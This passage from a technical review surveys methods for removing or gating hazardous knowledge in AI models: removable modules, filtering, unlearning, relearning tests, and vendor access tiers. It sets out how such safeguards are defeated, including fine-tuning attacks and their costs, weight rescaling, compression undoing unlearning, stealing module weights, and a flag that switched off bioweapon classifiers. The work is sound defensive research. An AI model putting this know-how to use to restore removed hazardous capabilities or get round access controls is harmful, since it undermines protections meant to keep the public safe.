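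They compared GRAM with three alternatives. The first was filtering, with a separate model for each of five combinations. The second was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Here the fixed model was a filtered one, and each domain had its own adapter. The third was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens when given hazardous text. The table gives averages over the five combinations.

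| Method | General text | Domains left on | Domains off | Domains off, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

The last column shows the results after the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from a missing domain. The MaxEnt model regained most of the knowledge, although MaxEnt had looked like the most thorough method. The GRAM model regained slightly more than the filtered model. The attack used only about 1.3% of the domain's training text, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover more, even from a filtered model.

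GRAM's advantage over filtering in the domains left enabled is harder to interpret. Its training sampled the hazardous datasets three or four times as often as their size would dictate, and this repetition may explain some of the advantage.

The averages also hide large differences between domains. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Much of the apparent success therefore comes from Lisp, the one domain that nobody considers dangerous. The adapters showed the same pattern, at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72, which suggests that the data, not GRAM, causes the differences. General web text, code and papers already teach a model a good deal about computer security. Loss cannot show whether the missing knowledge includes the dangerous part. In sentences the researchers picked as illustrations, switching a module off mostly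 made the model worse at predicting specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission", and hardly affected ordinary words.

### Sixteen models from one training run

Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, so one model has $2^4 = 16$ configurations. At the institute, the public agent could run with every module off, the staff agent with virology on for certified users, and the biosecurity agent with both virology and cybersecurity on. Filtering would need a separate training run for each configuration.

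Having sixteen settings is useful only if the modules work together. GRAM was never trained with more than one module on at a time, yet with all four on, its virology ratio fell only from 0.985 to 0.948 and its general-text ratio from 0.960 to 0.902. Adapters combined much less well, with the virology ratio falling from 0.951 to 0.780 and the general-text ratio from 0.948 to 0.761 when all four were on.

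Roland and colleagues report results for six of the sixteen configurations, with all modules off, each module on alone, and all modules on. They don't report results for the biosecurity agent's pair of modules, but pairs probably work, since the two extremes do. In the children's stories, the method also worked with up to 20 modules, although the model became slightly better at predicting the switched-off topics as the number of modules grew.

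### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. The table shows the average ratio for Lisp, nuclear physics and cybersecurity while only the virology module was on.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, fine-tuned | GRAM, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 1.051 | 1.089 |
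| 400 million | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.661 | 0.719 |
| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.579 | 0.613 |
| 2 billion | 0.427 | 0.434 | 0.474 | 0.502 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.449 | 0.448 |

Removal became more complete relative to the baseline as models grew, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The improvement after fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker always had the same half a million tokens, which was more than a fifth of a domain's training text for the smallest model but only about 0.2% for the largest. The results for the two largest sizes also come from a single run each.

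Roland and colleagues add that the ratios are relative. In absolute terms, a larger model with a module off is still better at the missing domain than a smaller one. A developer who wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon would therefore need to test for that directly at each size.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's ratio for virology, the domain left on, jumped to 1.506, clearly out of line with the other results. Roland and colleagues attribute this to changing how they combined batches at that size without also ending their oversampling of the hazardous data. The error does not affect the columns above, but it shows that the method is sensitive to details of the training setup.

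### Text that nobody labelled

All these results assume that every hazardous document is labelled correctly. To test imperfect labelling, Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels while training a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM trained on it with every module switched on and updated every part of the model. The ratio for the removed domains was 0.600 with GRAM, 0.851 with filtering and 0.854 with LoRA. After hostile fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.760 and the other two hardly changed, so GRAM lost most, but not all, of its lead.

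The likely explanation is an effect called absorption. Once labelled examples have made a module good at virology, further virology text mostly changes that module, even when the text is unlabelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured this in an earlier method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a small slice of each layer for one hazardous domain. SGTM is stricter than GRAM, because text labelled hazardous updates only the reserved slice, and the model processes text labelled safe with the slice set to zero. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model. After training, the developer deletes the slice.

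Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the hazardous domain. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted the removable module, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens, so the equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

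Another SGTM experiment removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Training the model took about 5% more computation than training an ordinary model to the same general performance. Recovering the biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data and seven times as many as for the unlearning method RMU. Part of that resistance may come from the SGTM model being slightly worse overall.

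GRAM's test hid labels at random, whereas real labelling mistakes probably cluster around borderline documents. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to that case because its labels came from an automatic topic classifier, and articles filed under medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. SGTM retained less biology knowledge than a model trained without the articles labelled as biology, and less than a second model whose training also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also retained more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the second model. This supports modules over filtering when labels are realistic, though only in one small model and with loss as the measure.

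A module can cover a single document rather than a whole subject. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about six million Wikipedia articles a random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, alongside 500 neurons that all articles shared. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts that only that article contained and kept facts found elsewhere. Some facts unique to the article survived because a model could infer them from related material. This approach could suit a developer who has to remove what a model learned from a single paper, but it would do little about a laboratory method that fifty papers describe unless the developer treated all fifty as one source.

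### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM and SGTM both require training from scratch, so they don't help a developer who already has a model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* presents REX, a method for adding modules to a model that is already trained. REX uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The method has four steps.

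1. Add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text uses much more than ordinary text does.
2. Train further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts. Ordinary text updates only the old ones and can't use the new ones at all.
3. Teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.
4. Remove the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

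The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters. Chance is 25%.

| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Cleaned up, new experts attached | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| New experts removed, no clean-up | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Clean-up of the original, no new experts | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts removed, then clean-up | 32.4 | 77.2 |

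Attaching the new experts restores 48 points (compare the second and last rows), which is the best evidence that they hold the knowledge. But removing them without the clean-up leaves most of the hazardous score intact, and unlearning accounts for much of the remaining reduction, because knowledge already spread through a finished model is hard to gather in one place.

The benefit of moving the knowledge is clearer after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, from which the researchers had removed the life sciences. The model that had received only the clean-up rose back to 78.8% on WMDP biology. REX reached 42.8%, but only because the developer fine-tuned it with the new experts attached and then removed them, along with any relearned biology. Someone who downloads the public version cannot do that, and when the researchers fine-tuned that version directly, its score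 rose to 63.0%.

REX also removed some legitimate biology knowledge. On a second model, Intern-S2, accuracy on ten biology and health subjects in MMLU was 68.2% after REX, compared with 85.8% after the clean-up alone. Accuracy on all other subjects differed by one point.

### Adapters as a simpler alternative

Separate adapters are an older way to tie knowledge to permissions. *AdapterSwap* (2024) divides an organisation's data into access categories and trains one LoRA adapter on each, so each adapter has the same access category as its data. *AC-LoRA* selects adapters based on their relevance to the user's question and the user's permissions. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains some adapters on raw records and others on masked ones, and uses a key sent with each request to determine which to load.

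For hazardous knowledge, adapters on a filtered base model did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison, and a developer can add one for a new domain without retraining anything else. Roland and colleagues also swapped the two designs, using adapters within GRAM's training and small MLPs within the adapters' training, and the results hardly changed. The results therefore depend on when and how the model learns the hazardous material, not on the shape of the part that stores it.

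The case for GRAM over adapters therefore rests on combining domains and coping with missing labels, each supported by one experiment. Adapters may also struggle to learn from larger amounts of hazardous data than the small amount used in the tests. An organisation that needs one domain at a time and trusts its labels would probably do better with adapters, which are much easier to build.

### Unproven steps

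Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has tested it at the scale of the leading models or inside a commercial training process, where routing every batch would add considerable complexity. The GRAM experiments also measure only prediction, not whether a model with its virology module off could still help a novice troubleshoot a virus culture.

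Roland and colleagues' models have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That stage normally updates all of a model's weights, so it could undo or strengthen the separation between core and modules. REX kept some separation after instruction training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning, using one adapter for behaviour to keep and another for behaviour to delete. It targets unintended behaviours, though, and hazardous knowledge may be harder to detect when it appears.

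*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "nearly impossible" to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from shared abilities without damaging the model. The results so far suggest this is too strong, because models with their modules off stay close to the baseline on general text. But hazardous knowledge is still hard to separate from related harmless knowledge. The 0.76 result for cybersecurity shows incomplete removal, and REX's losses in ordinary biology show that removal can also take out too much. Filtering has the same problem with entangled subjects, and modules inherit it.

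### Guarding the modules and the switch

Switching a module off does not delete it, so a thief who takes the complete weights can set every $m_i$ to 1. Modules protect against theft only if the stolen copy lacks them. The institute could run its public agent on servers that hold only the core, and keep the modules on the biosecurity team's machines. The two groups could then no longer share servers, which would give up part of the saving. If every server holds every module, the only barrier is a software setting, as with any other gate. A developer who publishes weights can delete the modules first, but then has to keep them from leaking. A module has 800 million parameters, about 6% of the model's size, so it would be a small file to steal.

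The switch also needs protection. It has to receive the user's clearance from a system the user cannot influence, and it must apply the right setting to each request when several users share a server. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which protects private adapters with secure hardware, proposes including the adapter's identity and the client's permitted uses in the authorisation of each request. It also suggests checking which adapter is in memory when owners take turns on a shared model. The same checks would suit GRAM. Roland and colleagues found that gradually raising a GRAM module's weight from 0 to 1 gradually restored the model's knowledge of its domain, with no visible change in general performance, so a partly active module would be easy to overlook.

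Nor does the switch control text that the model has already written. If each module carries a label $\ell_i$ and the core is public, the rule for combining labels gives

$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{i\,:\,m_i = 1} \ell_i.$$

An answer written with the virology module on is labeled restricted virology, even if the question was public. Without that label, a biosecurity agent could save the answer in notes that a public agent searches, and the public agent could repeat it even with all its modules off.

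## Does removed knowledge stay removed when someone can retrain the model?

Deleting a virology module, or never training on virology, protects a published model only if the knowledge is hard to restore, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make this difficult. Researchers disagree about how difficult removing the knowledge makes it.

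### How a relearning test works

A model that scores about 25% on WMDP may lack the knowledge or may only have stopped outputting it. Further training can show which is true, but asking more questions can't. Suppressed knowledge often comes back after a few dozen training updates because the attacker only has to undo a small change, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge has to learn it.

A relearning test fine-tunes the model on the removed subject and measures how much training it takes to reach a chosen level of performance, often that of an unfiltered model of the same size. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, write the recovery time as

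$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the released weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on the removed subject, and $\epsilon$ the loss level that counts as recovery. $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack, including the training method and its settings. Because recovery time depends on $\mathcal{A}$, a long recovery time may mean that the knowledge is absent, or only that the tester chose a poor attack.

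### Ten thousand steps

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues ran longer attacks than any of the ten earlier studies in their comparison. They fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models for two passes through the WMDP biology papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated all the weights and two trained adapters. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains adapters to push the activations for hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original.

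The filtered models learned some of the missing biology, but after the full 305 million tokens they still performed well below the unfiltered model. The researchers estimated that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models treated with the best unlearning methods. The two approaches differed even more clearly when the models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore restore the knowledge without meaning to.

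O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more. All four attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the cost of one attack at about $50. They expected the data to be the real obstacle. Collecting good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Dangerous data should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy, though nobody had measured how good the data has to be.

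### Searching for a better attack

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. If it is too low, the model barely changes and any safeguard looks durable. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retested ten earlier defences at several learning rates and counted the training steps each model needed to reach 60% on WMDP biology. The table shows a selection of the results. TAR is a method that trains a model to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks.

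| Model | Score before attack | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Llama with RMU | 25.9% | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Llama with TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strict filter | 40.8% | Not run | Not run | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

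None of the defences held at every learning rate. RMU looks durable at the lowest rate but lasts only 23 retraining steps at the highest. The filtered model was the slowest to recover at the highest rate, taking two to six times as long as the unlearned models, but it still needed only 126 steps, far fewer than 10,000.

The two results measure different things, so they are less contradictory than they look. O'Brien and colleagues used their versions of WMDP that guard against guessing from the options. In the later test, the filtered model's starting score of 40.8% suggests that such guessing was still possible, so part of its climb to 60% probably came from better test-taking rather than more knowledge of biology. The filtered model also has a different base model from the others in the table, so its lead over the unlearned models is hard to attribute to filtering alone.

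Rosati and colleagues also built their own defence, SpecDef. It greatly enlarges certain numbers inside a few layers and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same but ordinary fine-tuning becomes unstable and wrecks the model. With a strong enough setting, it worked at every learning rate they tried. But they proved that an attacker who understands the method can get round it by making the model larger. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. Such a defence may still stop careless users or people with little expertise.

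### Undone by rounding

Some unlearning fails without any retraining. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people compress it by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 in the common 4-bit formats). If unlearning moved a weight by less than the gap between two values, rounding can undo the change.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain why the changes are usually so small. Unlearning has to leave ordinary performance nearly intact, which limits how far the weights can move in total, and most methods spread that movement over the whole model. They derive the bound

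$$|\Delta\theta_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon_r}{|\mathcal{C}|\,\bar{F}}},$$

where $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change to one weight, $\epsilon_r$ is the permitted loss of ordinary performance, $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of weights that change, and $\bar{F}$ measures how sensitive ordinary performance is to them. For an 8-billion-parameter model with $\epsilon_r = 0.02$ and $\bar{F}$ around 1, the bound is about $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$. The smallest gap between rounded values is about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$, some 380 times larger.

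Their measurements are more mixed than this argument suggests. One unlearning method cut Llama's WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compression raised it only to 31.0%. In the worst case, compression restored 13.3 points of Qwen3-8B's cybersecurity score, about half of what unlearning had removed. In several other cases, the score stayed the same or fell after compression. Sadhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that reported up to 83% recovery, so the size of the effect depends on the method and the model.

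Their own method, MANSU, changes only the parts of the model that contribute most to the hazardous answers, and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. Compression then lowered Llama's biology score further, from 43.0% to 39.0%. The lower score is still well above chance, and surviving compression does not show that the unlearning would survive fine-tuning. Data filtering avoids the rounding problem because it doesn't rely on small edits that rounding could erase.

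### Protein models

In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published a cleaner test of filtering, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained matching filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text. The strictest filter removed every viral protein and closely related proteins from other organisms.

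Filtering was selective, and it became more effective as the models grew. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by how well the model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, rankings for viral proteins improved a good deal. Filtered models gained only 36% as much on viral proteins but 99% as much on all others. The average hides how uneven the loss was. Most of it fell on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while on the influenza family the largest filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

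Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, predicting viral sequences with the 3-billion-parameter model, took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), or $47 to $79 of rented processor time. The models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used to train them. The fine-tuning slightly worsened their predictions for other proteins.

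Even fine-tuning on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, closed 63% of the largest filtered model's original gap on viral mutations, though an unfiltered model given the same training still did better. Filtered language models had shown no such gain from Wikipedia, perhaps because encyclopaedia text has less in common with virology than non-viral proteins have with viral ones. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that simple probes can find dual-use signals in what filtered biological models have already learned.

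The $79 figure excludes the cost of finding the data. That is reasonable for viral proteins, since most are in public databases, but much less so for unpublished protocols. Recovery also cost more as the models grew, so the cost might become an obstacle at much larger sizes. When the researchers filtered out only some viral families, the models mostly lost ability on those families and did not compensate by learning from the others. This somewhat supports the restricted data levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

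### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

Filtering withholds hazardous documents, but it doesn't train the model against what it can pick up about the subject from everything else. Glarou and Jaggi use the withheld documents for that purpose in DETER. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting a removed document. In simplified form, that step is

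$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_F),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's prediction loss on the removed documents $D_F$, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to lower the loss, and this step adds it to raise the loss.

Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in millions, each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

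| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage grows with model size, and the largest model's general performance hardly changed. Performance on biology fell somewhat more than it did under filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, so even twenty times the resistance to retraining is very little. Each result also comes from a single pretraining run.

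Testing a model only before an attack can badly overstate how much knowledge has been removed. DETER keeps separate optimizer statistics, which are running records of past training updates, for learning and for suppression. In a side experiment, Glarou and Jaggi trained a small model with one set of statistics shared between the two. Its loss on medical papers before any attack rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, so it appeared to have lost far more knowledge. But fine-tuning restored that knowledge just as quickly, and nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps.

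Filtering alone withstood 0.1 million tokens of retraining here, compared with more than 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. At least part of the difference comes from how the two studies defined recovery. Here, the model had to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model learns quickly. The *Deep Ignorance* questions tested knowledge of particular facts.

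### Zero information and a one-step recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a model with no information about the removed data is not necessarily slow to relearn it. They measure information as mutual information, $I(D_H; \Theta)$, which is zero when the weights $\Theta$ are statistically independent of the hazardous dataset $D_H$. Perfect filtering achieves this in their setup, because the developer trains only on safe data drawn independently of the hazardous data.

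Their counterexample is a model with one relevant weight, $a$. The input $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the correct answer $Y$ is always equal to $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs zero whatever the input, and nobody can learn anything about the right answer from it. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(aX - Y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2,$$

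because $Y = X$ and $X^2 = 1$. The slope at $a = 0$ is $-1$, so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The model is now right every time.

The released model contained no information about the answer, but it already distinguished the two inputs, so training only had to connect that difference to the answer. A language model trained on ordinary biology might similarly have most of the vocabulary and concepts of virology already. How closely real models match this example is an empirical question. Rosati and colleagues also describe a model that contains equally little information but never recovers under the same kind of training, because its slope is zero at the start. Their proof rules out one kind of guarantee, but they say that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attacker down.

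They then challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result. An attacker can scale some of a model's weights up and matching ones down, which changes how the model responds to training without changing its answers. They did this to the filtered and unfiltered models and fine-tuned each for 293 steps. The first column gives accuracy on the questions used for fine-tuning, and the second on questions held back.

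| Model | Fine-tuning questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow it | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The paper concludes that the filtered model only appears resistant because of how its weights are scaled. The results don't fully support this. Rescaling closed the gap on questions the model had been trained on, but the filtered model still scored six points lower on new questions, which are a better test of knowledge. That six-point gap is also uncertain, because there were only three runs per model. In addition, the comparison rescaled only the filtered model, although by the paper's own reasoning both models should have the scaling that most helps an attacker. The experiment does show that the time a model takes to recover removed knowledge can change with the scaling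 of its weights.

### A less rosy view

When *Deep Ignorance* came out, Casper said in a University of Oxford (2025) press release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." In an autumn 2026 post, the paper's other lead author, O'Brien (2026), worries that it painted a "too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks the paper should have stressed that filtering is not enough for published weights, because an attacker can fine-tune the model or put the material in its context.

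The paper's measurements have not changed, but O'Brien now thinks a restored model could help an attacker more. In 2025 O'Brien assumed that someone who already had the relevant documents, or a search tool to find them, would gain little from a model that had also read them. That was plausible for chatbots. By late 2026, O'Brien was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock, despite already knowing how to code. By the same reasoning, someone with a folder of virology papers and no laboratory experience might gain a great deal from an agent that could work through them. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to help for a while but fail as models improve, and thinks lasting protection depends more on new science than on scaling up known techniques.

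### Where durability matters

A visitor who tries to jailbreak the institute's public agent can't change its weights, and neither can someone who plants instructions in a preprint. Against these attackers, it hardly matters whether the knowledge is absent or only suppressed, as long as the suppression withstands clever prompts. But customers can change the weights if a developer lets them fine-tune a hosted model, and some of the attacks that Casper and colleagues review used such a service. Removed knowledge could also return by accident, so the institute should test an unlearned model again after compressing it or adapting it to its own documents.

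Removed knowledge is hardest to keep removed when a model's weights are published or stolen, because one person can restore it and upload the restored model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A removal method that holds off most attackers therefore gives lasting protection only if it also holds off the most capable person willing to share the result. If a thief keeps the weights private, delaying recovery by weeks could still be useful.

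The existing experiments can't show how long the delay would be, because they use different models, data and definitions of recovery. A decisive test would train matching filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, as the protein study did, but on text and up to the scale of current open models. Independent attackers would choose the learning rate, optimizer and scaling that work best on each model. They would also find their own data, and the testers would record the time and money this took, because supplying a set of hazardous papers would remove the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues thought most important. The attack would succeed if the retrained model could help a novice with new laboratory problems, or harmless stand-ins for them, about as well as the unfiltered model can. If a few hundred public papers and $100 of computing were enough, filtering would do little to protect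 published weights. If the attackers needed thousands of documents that only specialists could write or obtain, filtering would provide substantial protection, particularly if access to those documents were also restricted.

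## Do access tiers hold in practice?

Someone who can't retrain a model has to get past its developer's access controls instead. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic controlled access to their most capable models with application forms, identity checks and tiers. Both companies have disclosed mistakes, so researchers can study how gating fails in use as well as in experiments.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

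Daybreak is OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, and its trusted-access programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds authorised test attacks and research into new vulnerabilities. In both tiers, models answer security requests they would otherwise refuse, which OpenAI calls "reduced refusals". The table shows the position in late November 2026.

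| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
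| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The Cyber models have extra training for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which announced the two tiers in August, reports how often its models responded to requests for advanced attacks, such as chains of exploits or ways round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber responded to 95.0%. Blue switches off the filters around the model but not the refusals it learned in training. For the most dangerous requests, then, access depends mainly on permission to use a different model, which is Wybitul's option of a separate model for each tier.

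Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. OpenAI verifies the make of the key, and a passkey saved on a phone does not count because its owner could copy it. Requiring the key stops someone with only a stolen password from logging in and makes an account harder to share, but it is no evidence of what the owner intends to do. Organisations apply separately and describe their security work and how they plan to use the models. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

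Daybreak is off by default, even after an organisation is approved. The organisation's owner has to turn it on for a particular project, and on the newer models each request must also specify it. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. An individual who removes the security key can lose approval, and then has to verify their identity and apply again.

Under these rules, the research institute could turn on Red for the biosecurity agent's project and leave it off for the staff agent. The institute could not use Daybreak for the public agent, because OpenAI forbids it in any service for customers or outside users.

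### One model under two names

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is on general release, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. When a request to Fable sets off a safety classifier, the system can hand it to a less capable model. At first, Anthropic did this in some cases without telling users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported in June that the company, after criticism, said it would start telling them. Honest users need to know when a weaker model is answering them, although the notice also shows an attacker which wording triggered the classifier.

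Anthropic runs two verification programmes that give approved users looser safeguards. Security teams apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. For a time after Fable's launch, Anthropic let researchers in biology and chemistry use only its Opus models for such work, while it set up an access programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants. Life scientists could apply by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November.

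Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them. It is preparing a system to monitor data in the customer's own storage instead. Until that system is ready, some cybersecurity customers with existing zero-retention agreements can keep them for Mythos 5.2, which leaves less data to examine if one of them misuses the model.

### Vetting in place of blocking

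GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for biology and drug discovery. Its main safeguard is OpenAI's choice of customers, whereas Fable combines open access with strict classifiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and runs no automated monitor that blocks unsafe answers as the model writes them.

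Applicants must show a legitimate scientific mission, a credible use and the ability to control who in their organisation can use the model. OpenAI checks that businesses are genuine and runs compliance screening. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity and public health, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends that route to allied partners. Customers must limit access to staff who need it and guard against insider misuse. OpenAI monitors use and can narrow or revoke access if a customer's activity no longer matches the approved purpose.

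OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. Its extra training did not target virology, and it scored below the general model GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. But it was built from GPT-5.5, so it kept whatever virology knowledge that model had.

OpenAI took Rosalind out of research preview on 11 September 2026. Eligible organisations worldwide can now apply and will receive new Rosalind models as they come out, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. Each expansion makes the vetting more important, because no real-time block stops a dishonest customer who passes it.

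### Gates that opened by mistake

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification of individual Blue users and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised and invited the owners to reapply, but did not promise to approve them. Its notice omits the number of accounts, any dates, and whether anyone unsuitable gained access. The danger was probably small, because Blue made little difference to the response to requests for advanced attacks. Some honest users presumably lost access in the correction.

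Anthropic made a much larger mistake on the platforms where paid contractors conversed with its models and rated the answers. Traffic from these platforms carried a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the figures.

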